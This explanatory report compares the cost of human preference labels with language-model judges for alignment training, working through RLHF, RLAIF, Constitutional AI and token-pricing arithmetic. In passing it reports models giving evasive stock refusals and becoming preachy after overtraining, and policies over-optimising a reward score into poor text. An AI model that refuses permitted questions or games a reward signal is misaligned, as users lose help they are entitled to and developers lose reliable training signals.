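# Model compute versus human labelling as a source of alignment feedback: what each costs

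## How people and models give alignment feedback, and how its cost is counted

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After this stage, the model is about as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Turning it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests takes further training, which requires alignment feedback, a record of which answers are good and which are bad. At first, developers paid people to read a model's answers and mark the better ones. Since 2022, they have also used other language models to judge the answers, paying only for the computing. Feedback from paid people, whether crowdworkers or experts, is usually called human annotation, while labels, scores and comments from a language model are called AI feedback.

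The costs of human and model feedback are hard to compare because human labelling is measured in hours of work and model feedback in tokens. The amount of feedback needed also depends on the training method. A developer may need one verdict per pair of answers or millions of verdicts in a single training run.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes an example with two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other is a structured plan with steps for tonight, daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. An annotator reads both and marks the better one. In the chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert adds that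 the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so the label is still useful even if both answers are wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected feedback for InstructGPT, a project that set the pattern for later work. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors with a screening test, trained them and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors wrote good answers from scratch, which OpenAI used for a first round of training, and also compared answers. To save time, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of judging a single pair. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference labels. Labels from one ranking share a prompt and draw on the same few answers, so 36 of them carry less information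 than 36 labels from separate prompts. The same price "per label" can therefore buy quite different amounts of information.

The labels then train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives an answer a single numerical score. If the two answers about sleep score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's implied probability that people prefer the first is

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

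Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the annotator chose the long plan over the short answer. If the reward model scores the plan one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the plan one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The training step then moves the two scores towards the annotator's order.

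In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model replaces the annotator. The policy, the model being trained, generates complete answers, called rollouts, to a set of prompts. The reward model scores every rollout, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score tends to produce high-scoring text that reads badly. The whole sequence of stages is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody needs to label anything in the last stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on labels for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts without labels.

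### A judge in the annotator's place

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with a judge, a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers. The judge supplies the preference label, and in the basic version everything after that stays the same.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe how a model judge labels a pair of answers. The judge's prompt starts with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. It then gives the question, the two answers numbered 1 and 2, and a closing line that asks for a choice. The developer can take the label from the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, without waiting for a written verdict. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, the pair gets the label (0.3, 0.7), and the reward model trains on that split instead of on a plain win for one side.

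Two practices make model labelling more expensive. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They also had the judge write an explanation before its verdict. The tokens a model generates to work through a problem before giving a verdict are called reasoning tokens, and recent models can produce thousands of them for a single judgement.

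A judge also needs a standard, such as written principles or a rubric. Written principles are general rules that apply to any prompt, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert prints one for a request that a museum curator name five obscure artifacts. Its hard rules include exactly five distinct objects, each from a different culture and period, and its softer criteria concern clarity and organisation. If a model writes a rubric for each prompt, the tokens it uses should be counted in the cost of AI feedback.

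Feedback can also be a critique, which is a written criticism of an answer. A revision is the answer rewritten in response. For the one-sentence advice on sleep, the critique might be that it never mentions when to see a doctor. The revision would add that, and the developer could train the policy directly on the revised answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) combined critiques, revisions and AI preference labels, all guided by one short list of written principles.

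### Labelling once or judging throughout

In the pipeline just described, the judge labels a fixed dataset before reinforcement learning starts. The developer trains the reward model on these labels and then no longer needs the judge. This is one-off labelling, and human annotation normally works the same way.

The reward model learns from answers that the policy produced at the beginning. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those in the dataset, and the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". One remedy is to collect fresh labels at intervals and retrain the reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct method, in which the judge itself scores each new rollout from 1 to 10, without a separate reward model. Running the judge on every rollout throughout reinforcement learning is called in-loop judging.

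The number of calls then depends on different things:

one-off calls = pairs × orders per pair

in-loop calls = prompts × rollouts per prompt × passes through the prompts × calls per rollout

In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the preference dataset holds 92,000 pairs, so labelling every pair in both orders takes 184,000 model calls. The reinforcement learning makes eight passes over roughly 117,000 prompts, which produces about 935,000 rollouts at one per prompt in each pass. An in-loop judge has to score every rollout, which takes about five times as many calls as labelling the dataset.

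Five is low by current standards. Many newer algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt and reward each answer for beating the group's average. With groups of eight, the same run needs about 7.5 million calls. It needs 75 million if the judge checks ten rubric items in separate calls. Comparing answers in pairs also takes more calls than scoring them singly. Eight answers form 28 pairs, which take 56 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring the answers singly takes eight.

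A developer can reuse a labelled dataset to train several reward models and restart reinforcement learning as often as necessary, at no further labelling cost. With in-loop judging, the developer pays for new model calls at every restart, and also for the calls made in failed runs. But in-loop judging avoids the cost of labelling and reward-model training, so a fair comparison subtracts both from its cost. People are too slow to judge in the loop. At two minutes a verdict, 935,000 rollouts would take them about 31,000 hours, and the training run would have to wait.

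### The price of a human label

Most of the cost of a human label is time. An annotator has to read the prompt and both answers and then decide, and the developer pays for those minutes at the annotator's wage. Several other charges sit on top, and a simple way to write the total is

cost per human label = (1 + m) × (r × t × w + q + F/n)

where t is the time per verdict, w the hourly wage and r the number of people who label the same pair. Developers often want more than one, since annotators disagree and a majority is steadier than a single opinion. The term q covers quality checks on each label. F is the fixed cost of recruiting, screening and training the annotators, spread over n labels, and m is the margin of the vendor that organises the work.

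To illustrate with round numbers, two minutes of an annotator's reading time at $15 an hour costs $0.50, so three annotators cost $1.50. Quality checks add $0.20, and $3,000 of training spread over 10,000 labels adds $0.30, bringing the subtotal to $2.00. A 25 per cent margin raises the price to $2.50 per label, five times the cost of one annotator's reading time. If the developer then discards one label in five, each usable label costs a little over $3. Lambert says such waste is common, particularly in the first batches of a contract, while the buyer and the vendor are still settling what the instructions mean.

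Expertise enters through w, and length through t. Pairs of long technical answers that only a specialist can compare raise both at once.

### The price of a model label

A developer who rents a judge through a provider's interface pays by the token, at one rate for input (the text that goes in) and a higher rate for output (the text that comes out). *CAVEWOMAN*, a study of how models behave when researchers compress their prompts and answers, gives the standard formula for one call. In words, *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) multiplies input tokens by the input price, multiplies output tokens by the output price, and adds the two. For a label, the developer sums this over every call that the label takes:

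cost per model label = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

If a judge model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (again, round figures for illustration), a call with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs $0.004, split equally between input and output. Running the comparison in both orders brings the cost to $0.008 per label. If the judge also generates 5,000 reasoning tokens before each verdict, the input cost is unchanged, but the label costs about $0.11, more than 13 times as much.

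*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, reports that the output charge for Google's Gemini models includes the thinking tokens as well as the answer. A developer who counts only the visible verdict would badly underestimate the bill. The paper also lists a separate, usually much lower, price for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. This helps model judges in particular, because the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt are identical in every call. Some providers charge extra for storing the text. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same pair of answers can use more tokens with one judge than with another.

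The break-even length, calculated from both prices, is the number of tokens per label at which AI feedback costs as much as a human label. At the illustrative prices above, a judge would have to generate about 250,000 output tokens per label, across both orders, to reach $2.50. This figure depends on every term in the two formulas, so a break-even length is hard to interpret without the prices used to calculate it.

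### Operations per token, and why output costs more

Token prices include a provider's margin and change often, so counting arithmetic operations gives a steadier measure. A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With N parameters, that is about 2N operations for each input or output token. A judge with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for a call of 1,200 tokens.

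Many current models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only part of the network, so N in the rule should count only their active parameters. The rule also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats this omission as negligible for small dense models with answers of a few dozen tokens, but not for models that reason at length. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the missing term. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, attention adds about 2 per cent to the 2N term at 1,000 tokens of context and equals it at roughly 53,000. The rule is therefore adequate for short verdicts but underestimates the compute needed for very long ones.

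Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, even though both take the same arithmetic, because a model has to generate its output one token at a time. It can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but each output token depends on the last, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every step. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the reading phase as compute-bound and the generating phase as memory-bound.

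Erdil's equations show how much longer a chip can spend reading memory than doing arithmetic. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, reads at most 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, fetching the parameters takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a fiftieth of a millisecond. Providers close the gap by processing many requests together, so that they can use each fetch for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 simultaneous requests.

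That does not remove the difference entirely, because each request has its own stored record of earlier tokens, which the chip must also fetch and which other requests cannot share. Customers also want fast answers, which cost more. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, generating tokens at the highest possible speed costs three times as much as the arithmetic alone. One-off labelling can usually be done slowly in large batches, which makes a judge cheaper to run, but a training run that is waiting for its rewards leaves less room for delay.

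### Costs outside the price per label

Both formulas leave out some costs. Lee and colleagues note that their cost comparison excludes training annotators and setting up the judge, and the setup can take substantial work. They tried eleven prompts for the summarisation judge on a sample of three to four thousand pairs. At two calls per pair, that took 66,000 to 88,000 calls before the judge produced any labels for training, in addition to the researchers' time.

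Testing a prompt also normally requires a set of human labels, because the test measures agreement, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the human one. Lee and colleagues could use public datasets, but a developer with a new kind of task has to buy the labels. At the illustrative prices used above, 3,000 human labels cost $7,500. Spread over 92,000 model labels, that adds about 8 cents to each, ten times the price of the judge's own short verdict. For a cheap judge, most of the cost of AI feedback may therefore be human annotation. The test also needs repeating whenever the judge or the task changes.

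Both sources of feedback can also cause delays. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as a series of weekly batches over about six weeks, with work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding scheduled weeks in advance. The policy may have changed by the time the labels arrive, which makes the data less useful. A model judge can relabel a dataset as soon as the developer rewrites the judge's principles. But when the judge works inside the training loop, the chips that train the policy stand idle whenever verdicts arrive more slowly than rollouts, and the developer still pays for those chips by the hour.

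## Calculating the compute for critique, revision and judging

Constitutional AI is a useful case for estimating these costs because Bai and colleagues published the size of their model and the number of prompts, revisions and comparisons. They did not publish the total cost, the length of each call or the price of running it. Assuming values for the last two gives a rough cost for repeating the work today on rented chips, though Anthropic's own costs in 2022 may have been quite different.

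### The procedure, call by call

Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without using any human labels for harmlessness. They started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would usually assist with a crime if asked. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them while trying to bait earlier models, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 when prompted with a few examples.

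Each prompt then went through a loop. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The next call gives the model this exchange and an instruction to identify what is harmful about the answer. The model writes a critique saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A further call includes an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model produces a refusal with a short explanation. The revised answer replaces the original, and the loop starts again without the old answer and critique, so later rounds need not be longer than the first.

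The researchers ran four rounds on every prompt. For each round they drew a pair of instructions at random from 16 pairs they had written. One pair covered racism and sexism, for example, and another covered suitability for children. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

To produce the preference labels, the fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose the less harmful one. The judge was given the conversation, one of 16 further principles, and the answers as options A and B. In the basic version, the judge generated no text, and its probabilities for A and B served as the label. One comparison per prompt gave 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the 135,296 labels for helpfulness, and the reward model was trained on both sets.

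### From calls to dollars

The critique-and-revision stage takes one call for the first answer and two for each of the four rounds, which makes nine calls per prompt. Turning calls into dollars takes several assumptions:

- Every call goes to a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the paper, at two operations per parameter per token. Attention is left out.
- Every call uses 1,000 tokens, counting input and output together.
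- An H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak.
- The work reaches either 40 per cent of that peak, with large and well-packed batches, or 5 per cent, with small batches and idle time.
- An H100 costs $3.39 an hour to rent.

The rental price is the median from one widely cited aggregator, reported in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) alongside an on-demand range of about $2 to $12. The two utilisation figures are guesses meant to bracket the likely range.

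One call takes 2 × 52 billion × 1,000 operations, or about 10¹⁴. A GPU finishes it in a quarter of a second at 40 per cent utilisation and in about two seconds at 5 per cent. Nine calls for each of 182,831 prompts come to 1.65 million calls and 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The whole stage therefore takes 119 GPU-hours and costs about $400 at 40 per cent utilisation, or 951 GPU-hours and about $3,200 at 5 per cent. The table adds the labelling stage on the same assumptions.

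| Step | Calls | Cost at 40% utilisation | Cost at 5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 182,831 | $45 | $358 |
| Critiques | 731,324 | $179 | $1,432 |
| Revisions | 731,324 | $179 | $1,432 |
| Answer pairs for the judge | 365,662 | $90 | $716 |
| Judge's comparisons | 182,831 | $45 | $358 |
| Total | 2,193,972 | $537 | $4,297 |

The table leaves out generating the 140,335 model-written prompts and sampling two answers to each of the helpfulness prompts, which together would add about 411,000 calls, or 19 per cent. It also excludes the training.

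The length of a call is probably the least certain assumption. Bai and colleagues print one example about shoplifting in which the prompt, first answer, critique and revision total a little over 200 words, so 1,000 tokens looks generous. But the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples at the start of the prompt. The five they print run to about 1,400 words, or close to 2,000 tokens. Calls of 3,000 tokens would triple the total cost to roughly $1,600 or $12,900, though a developer could avoid most of that increase by storing the processed examples and reusing them.

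The rental price matters less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists a one-year contract price of $2.35 an hour for March 2026, which would reduce the lower total to about $370. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's reserved capacity at $5.97 an hour, which would raise the higher total to about $7,600.

### The same number of human labels

Lee and colleagues use an estimate of $0.67 per human label. At that price, 182,831 labels cost about $122,500, and at $1 each they cost about $182,800. The nine-call revision stage costs about 0.3% to 2.6% of the lower figure.

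That comparison slightly understates the model's cost advantage, because the revision stage produces 731,000 rewritten answers and a person takes much longer to rewrite an answer than to choose between two. It is fairer to compare human labels with the judging alone, because people would have needed the same pairs of answers to choose from. The judging costs $45 to $358, so the human labels cost at least 340 times as much.

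The saving on the whole project is much smaller, because AI feedback replaced only the harmlessness labels. The human helpfulness labels would cost about $90,600 at $0.67 each. With the $537 to $4,297 of compute, the feedback would cost $91,000 to $95,000 in total, compared with $213,000 if people had labelled all 318,127 comparisons. The switch therefore saves 55 to 57 per cent, and nearly all the remaining cost is human annotation.

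Testing the models also cost money. Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 comparisons from crowdworkers to evaluate 24 versions. At $0.67 each, the comparisons would cost $12,300, almost three times the cost of the compute even if utilisation was low. The true price was probably higher, because the workers also wrote the human side of every conversation. The procedure also started from a helpful model that had itself needed human feedback.

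### Which tokens improve the answers

Critiques account for four of the nine calls in the revision stage. Bai and colleagues tested whether they were necessary by having models of several sizes revise their answers without them, then scoring the results with a reward model trained on human harmlessness labels. Critiques improved the scores of small models, but those of large models only slightly. The researchers found many of the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critiques partly because written critiques make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Dropping them would reduce the revision stage from nine calls to five, and its cost to about $220 or $1,800.

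Later revisions also seem to improve responses less than the first. The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, but the researchers warn that reward-model scores become less reliable at high values. They judged from reading samples that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later ones made minor improvements. The helpfulness score fell as revisions accumulated.

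The shoplifting example shows what the extra rounds can look like. The first revision already refuses and suggests food banks. The second critique describes that answer as perfect, but the model still rewrites it with a few extra words. The third revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the model removes the statement that theft is against the law.

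Stopping after one critique and one revision would take three calls per prompt, a third of the compute. However, these scores and impressions concern only the revised answers, and a model trained on them might still benefit from the variety that later rounds provide. Variety was also the researchers' reason for using 16 principles. Using more principles adds no calls. It did not raise the harmlessness score, but it made the revisions more diverse, which the researchers expected to help during reinforcement learning.

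Having the judge reason before it chooses also uses tokens. The researchers wrote 217 difficult comparisons, added 221 from earlier work, and tested how often models picked the better answer. Larger models were considerably more accurate when asked to think step by step before choosing. Sampling five chains of reasoning and averaging the results helped a little more, but used five times as many tokens.

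The effect on the trained assistant was smaller. Crowdworkers found the assistant trained with a reasoning judge slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than the one trained with a judge that did not reason. After writing out its reasoning for an answer, the judge also gave that answer a probability close to 100 per cent, so the label no longer reflected how close the comparison was. The assistant trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got their best results by restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

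### The break-even length

The break-even length puts the comparison in terms of a single label:

break-even length = price of a human label / price of an output token

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume tasks such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Luna were the same. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes as the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields, cost $8 per million tokens for input and $40 for output, as did OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies also had a half-price tier, which Anthropic offered for batches of requests that could wait.

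| Judge | Output price per million tokens | Break-even at $0.67 per human label | Break-even at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.50 | 1,340,000 tokens | 2,000,000 tokens |
| Cheap model, half price | $0.25 | 2,680,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Frontier model | $40 | 16,750 | 25,000 |
| Frontier model, half price | $20 | 33,500 | 50,000 |

A strict calculation would subtract the cost of the input first. With the frontier judge, reading 1,000 tokens costs $0.008, the same as writing 200 tokens, so the correction is small unless the judge is called many times.

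The 52-billion-parameter model on rented chips is much closer in price to the cheap judge than to the frontier one. On the assumptions above, it costs $0.24 to $1.96 per million tokens, whether input or output. Its break-even length at $0.67 is 340,000 to 2.7 million tokens.

For a cheap judge, the limit is too high for ordinary use ever to reach. A frontier judge reaches it much sooner, and how soon depends on how the developer runs the judge. The next table assumes 1,000 input tokens per call and full list prices. Each vote is a separate verdict on the same pair, and the developer combines the votes by majority or average.

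| How the judge labels one pair | Output tokens | Cheap model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, one-token verdict | 1 | $0.0001 | $0.008 |
| Both orders, 200 tokens per call | 400 | $0.0004 | $0.03 |
| Both orders, five votes in each, 200 tokens per call | 2,000 | $0.002 | $0.16 |
| One order, 30,000 tokens | 30,000 | $0.015 | $1.21 |
| Both orders, 30,000 tokens per call | 60,000 | $0.03 | $2.42 |
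| Both orders, five votes in each, 30,000 tokens per call | 300,000 | $0.15 | $12.08 |

Judging each pair in both orders and taking several votes multiplies the cost, but a frontier judge that writes short verdicts can do both for about a quarter of the price of a $0.67 human label. If the frontier judge deliberates for 30,000 tokens, a single judgment costs more than a human label, even at the higher of the two label prices. Half-price processing lowers the cost to $0.60, just under the $0.67 label, but judging the pair in both orders raises it above $1. The cheap judge can run ten deliberations of 30,000 tokens for less than a quarter of the price of the human label.

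Caching the instructions saves little on long deliberations, because the input makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost. The cost depends mainly on the output price and the length of the reasoning. Output prices do fall. Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, cost $50 per million output tokens according to Anthropic, so its break-even length at $0.67 was 13,400 tokens.

The price of human labels matters just as much. If a specialist charges $20 to compare two technical answers, the frontier judge can write 500,000 tokens for the same price. Long deliberation by an expensive model therefore makes little financial sense as a replacement for quick crowdworker labels, but it might make sense as a replacement for experts.

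All these figures are for one-off labelling. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used about 1.28 million prompts, seven times as many as the judge had labelled, and scored the rollouts with the reward model. If a frontier judge had instead scored one rollout per prompt, with 30,000 tokens of reasoning each time, one pass through the prompts would have cost about $1.55 million. With a cheap judge, it would have cost about $19,400.

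### Labelling fewer pairs

A developer can also save money by sending fewer pairs to the judge. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, write the cost of labelling a dataset as

cost = N · M · L² · α

where N is the number of pairs, M the size of the judge, L the length of the text and α a constant for the cost of one unit of computation. Their method needs the judge for only a quarter of the pairs, so it costs ¼ · N · M · L² · α.

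The other three quarters of the pairs get their labels from how their answers were made. If a developer instructs a model to answer well and then to answer badly, nobody needs to judge which answer is better. The two answers in such a pair are easy to tell apart. Pairs of moderate difficulty combine an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one. The hardest pairs consist of two ordinary answers, and only these go to the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model trains on the easy pairs first and the hard ones last.

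Labels assigned without a judge are sometimes wrong. Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check the pairs of moderate difficulty, and it preferred the supposedly worse answer in 11 to 15 per cent of them when a 2-billion-parameter model had written the answers, and in 1 to 3 per cent when a 32-billion-parameter model had. Skipping the judge is therefore safer for a developer with a capable model.

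To test the effect on training, the researchers used the same number of pairs for each method and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with its answers before training. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Training data | Pairs the judge labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
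| Only deliberately good and bad answers | None | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Mixed pairs, stages in random order | A quarter | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Mixed pairs, from easy to hard | A quarter | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Only ordinary answers | All | 88% | 90% | 85% |

With the stages shuffled, labelling a quarter of the pairs did about as well as labelling all of them on summarisation, but 2 to 3 points worse on the other tasks. The gain came from ordering the stages from easy to hard. Even labelling none of the pairs came within 4 points of labelling them all. One model made these judgements, though, and people might have ranked the methods differently.

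The L² in the formula makes compute grow with the square of text length, whereas the rule of two operations per parameter makes it grow in proportion to length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 multiplies compute by 900 under the formula and by 30 under the rule. Erdil's attention term, applied to a model of the judge's dimensions, puts the true factor at about 38, so the rule is much closer at these lengths. The formula still works for comparing methods that use texts of similar length, because L then cancels out.

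Lin and colleagues assign the same labelling cost to two baselines whose judges work differently. One adds a written rationale and a second pass in reverse order, and a developer would have to include those extra calls in α.

Choosing which pairs to label can also use up the saving. One of the competing methods ranks pairs by difficulty with a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, which must read every pair. If a unit of computation costs the same for both models, labelling a quarter of the pairs this way costs 1.25 times as much as labelling all of them. Lin and colleagues avoid this step because they know roughly how hard each pair is from how they made it.

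Labelling only a quarter of the 182,831 comparisons in Constitutional AI would reduce the judging cost from $45 to $11 at high utilisation, a negligible saving. With a frontier judge that writes 30,000 tokens in each order, it would reduce the cost from $442,000 to $110,000, a little less than the $122,500 for a full set of human labels. But human labels for the same quarter would cost only $30,600. Labelling fewer pairs reduces both costs in proportion, so the break-even length stays the same.

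### Cost and quality

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. A judge that picks answers at random uses as many tokens as one that always picks the better answer, so a developer can only find out by experiment whether cheap feedback is worth having.

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to converse with two models at once and choose the better answer to each message. At a given level of helpfulness, the crowdworkers rated assistants trained with AI labels as less harmful than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The assistants trained with AI labels also almost never dodged a sensitive question, while those trained with human labels often gave a stock refusal.

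The comparison was not quite even because the crowdworkers' instructions had changed. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project, whose crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers. For the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained the model's objection over an equally harmless one that avoided the subject. Training on the human labels had therefore encouraged evasiveness, which counted against a model in the new test. Some of the advantage of AI feedback may have come from its newer instructions, and fresh human labels collected under those instructions might have narrowed the gap.

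However, applying new instructions costs much less with a model judge than with human labellers. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became preachy and added stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. After such a change, relabelling every pair with a model judge costs $45 to $358 on the assumptions used here, while a new set of human labels costs at least $122,500.

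## Published estimates of the price per label

The $0.67 price of a human label comes from an appendix in which Lee and colleagues estimate that human labels cost more than ten times as much as model labels. Other researchers have made similar comparisons since 2023, with ratios from about 10 to about 1,000. Much of this range comes from how each team counted, so it helps to redo the arithmetic.

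### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Lee and colleagues based the price of a human label on the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words for classification, or about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post and its two candidate summaries average 304 words, about six units, which gives $0.67 per label. Google's lowest and highest prices would give $0.55 and $0.78.

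The model price is also hypothetical. Google's PaLM 2 produced the labels, but the calculation uses OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. With 830 input tokens, 61 output tokens and two orders per pair, a label costs

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057,

about a twelfth of the human price. However, the judge worked in two steps. It wrote an explanation, then read the whole prompt again with the explanation attached, and the calculation charges only for the first reading. Paying for both would raise the price to $0.11 and lower the ratio to six. A developer could avoid the second charge by asking for the explanation and verdict in one reply.

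GPT-4's 2023 prices are out of date. At November 2026 prices, the same tokens would cost about $0.0002 with Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, and $0.018 with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. If the human price stayed at $0.67, a human label would cost about 3,000 times as much as one from the cheaper models and 37 times as much as one from the more expensive ones.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) estimated the price of a human label from a wage instead of a list price. They took three minutes per comparison from earlier work and assumed $15 an hour, or $0.75 per label. Their own GPT-4 evaluations cost about $0.05 each, a fifteenth as much. They don't state whether that covers one order of the two responses or both. If it covers one, a label that uses both orders costs $0.10 and the ratio falls to 7.5. The assumed wage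 affects the ratio even more. They also mention workers in Kenya who labelled violent text for OpenAI at less than $2 an hour. At $2, a three-minute human label would cost $0.10, twice as much as one GPT-4 evaluation.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of tools for testing training methods on simulated human feedback, reports a larger ratio. The researchers paid crowdworkers $21 an hour and spent $3,000 on labels for 10,000 pairs, or $0.30 each, which implies about 51 seconds per pair. Their simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000, a fiftieth as much, though the paper's introduction puts the ratio at 45. They kept the price down by putting several comparisons in one prompt and by spreading the work over 13 simulated annotators, which combined different models and prompts. They also reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, a step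 that a developer who wanted the best possible labels would leave out.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports the cost of labelling a prompt with nine answers, which form 36 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, judged every pair in both orders for ¥0.32 per prompt. A method that first checked mathematical and multiple-choice answers against a reference answer cost ¥0.35 per prompt. Human labels cost ¥6.3 per pair with three annotators, and the paper puts the human cost of a whole prompt at about ¥150.

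Those last two figures are inconsistent, since 36 pairs at ¥6.3 each would cost ¥227, not ¥150. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The human labels cost about 430 to 470 times as much as the model labels if the total is ¥150, or 650 to 710 times as much if it is ¥227. With one annotator per pair instead of three, the human total would be ¥76 and the ratio 216 to 236.

### Estimates since 2025

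*ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark in which models improve their code over several turns, prices written feedback. In the most expensive case, GPT-4o gave feedback on 15,905 turns, using 26.4 million input tokens and 5.5 million output tokens. At $5 and $15 per million, respectively, this cost $215, or about $0.014 per turn. Human feedback would cost about $14,792, or 69 times as much, assuming 96 seconds per turn at the average American private-sector wage of $35.04 an hour. However, nobody tested whether a person could write comparable feedback in that time.

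*UltraFeedback* (2023), a public dataset of model-written scores and comments, contains 255,864 pieces of written feedback. At the *ConvCodeWorld* rates, that much feedback would cost roughly $3,500 from GPT-4o and $238,000 from people.

Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. A human label therefore costs at least 100 times as much, and can cost more than 1,000 times as much. The model figure is reasonable for a short verdict, since a call with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs $0.008 at the GPT-4o prices above, although judging each pair in both orders would raise this to $0.016.

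### Human and model labels for hate speech

Most of these estimates compare a model's token costs with an assumed human wage or list price. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, instead paid for both human and model labels and trained the same classifiers on them. The task was to decide whether a German TikTok comment was hostile to immigrants. People and models both judged whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment that did both counted as hostile. These labels describe single comments, so they are not preference labels, but the costs arise in the same way.

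Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416 ($0.083 each), including the platform's fee. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28 ($0.0011 each) at the half-price batch rate. The crowdworkers cost 77 times as much per comment.

The paper reports a saving of only about tenfold because it compares the total cost of each training set. It puts the cost of the 3,800 human labels used for training at $316, about 11 times the $28 for GPT-5.2's labels. GPT-5.2 labelled almost seven times as many comments, so each human label cost about 77 times as much as one from the model.

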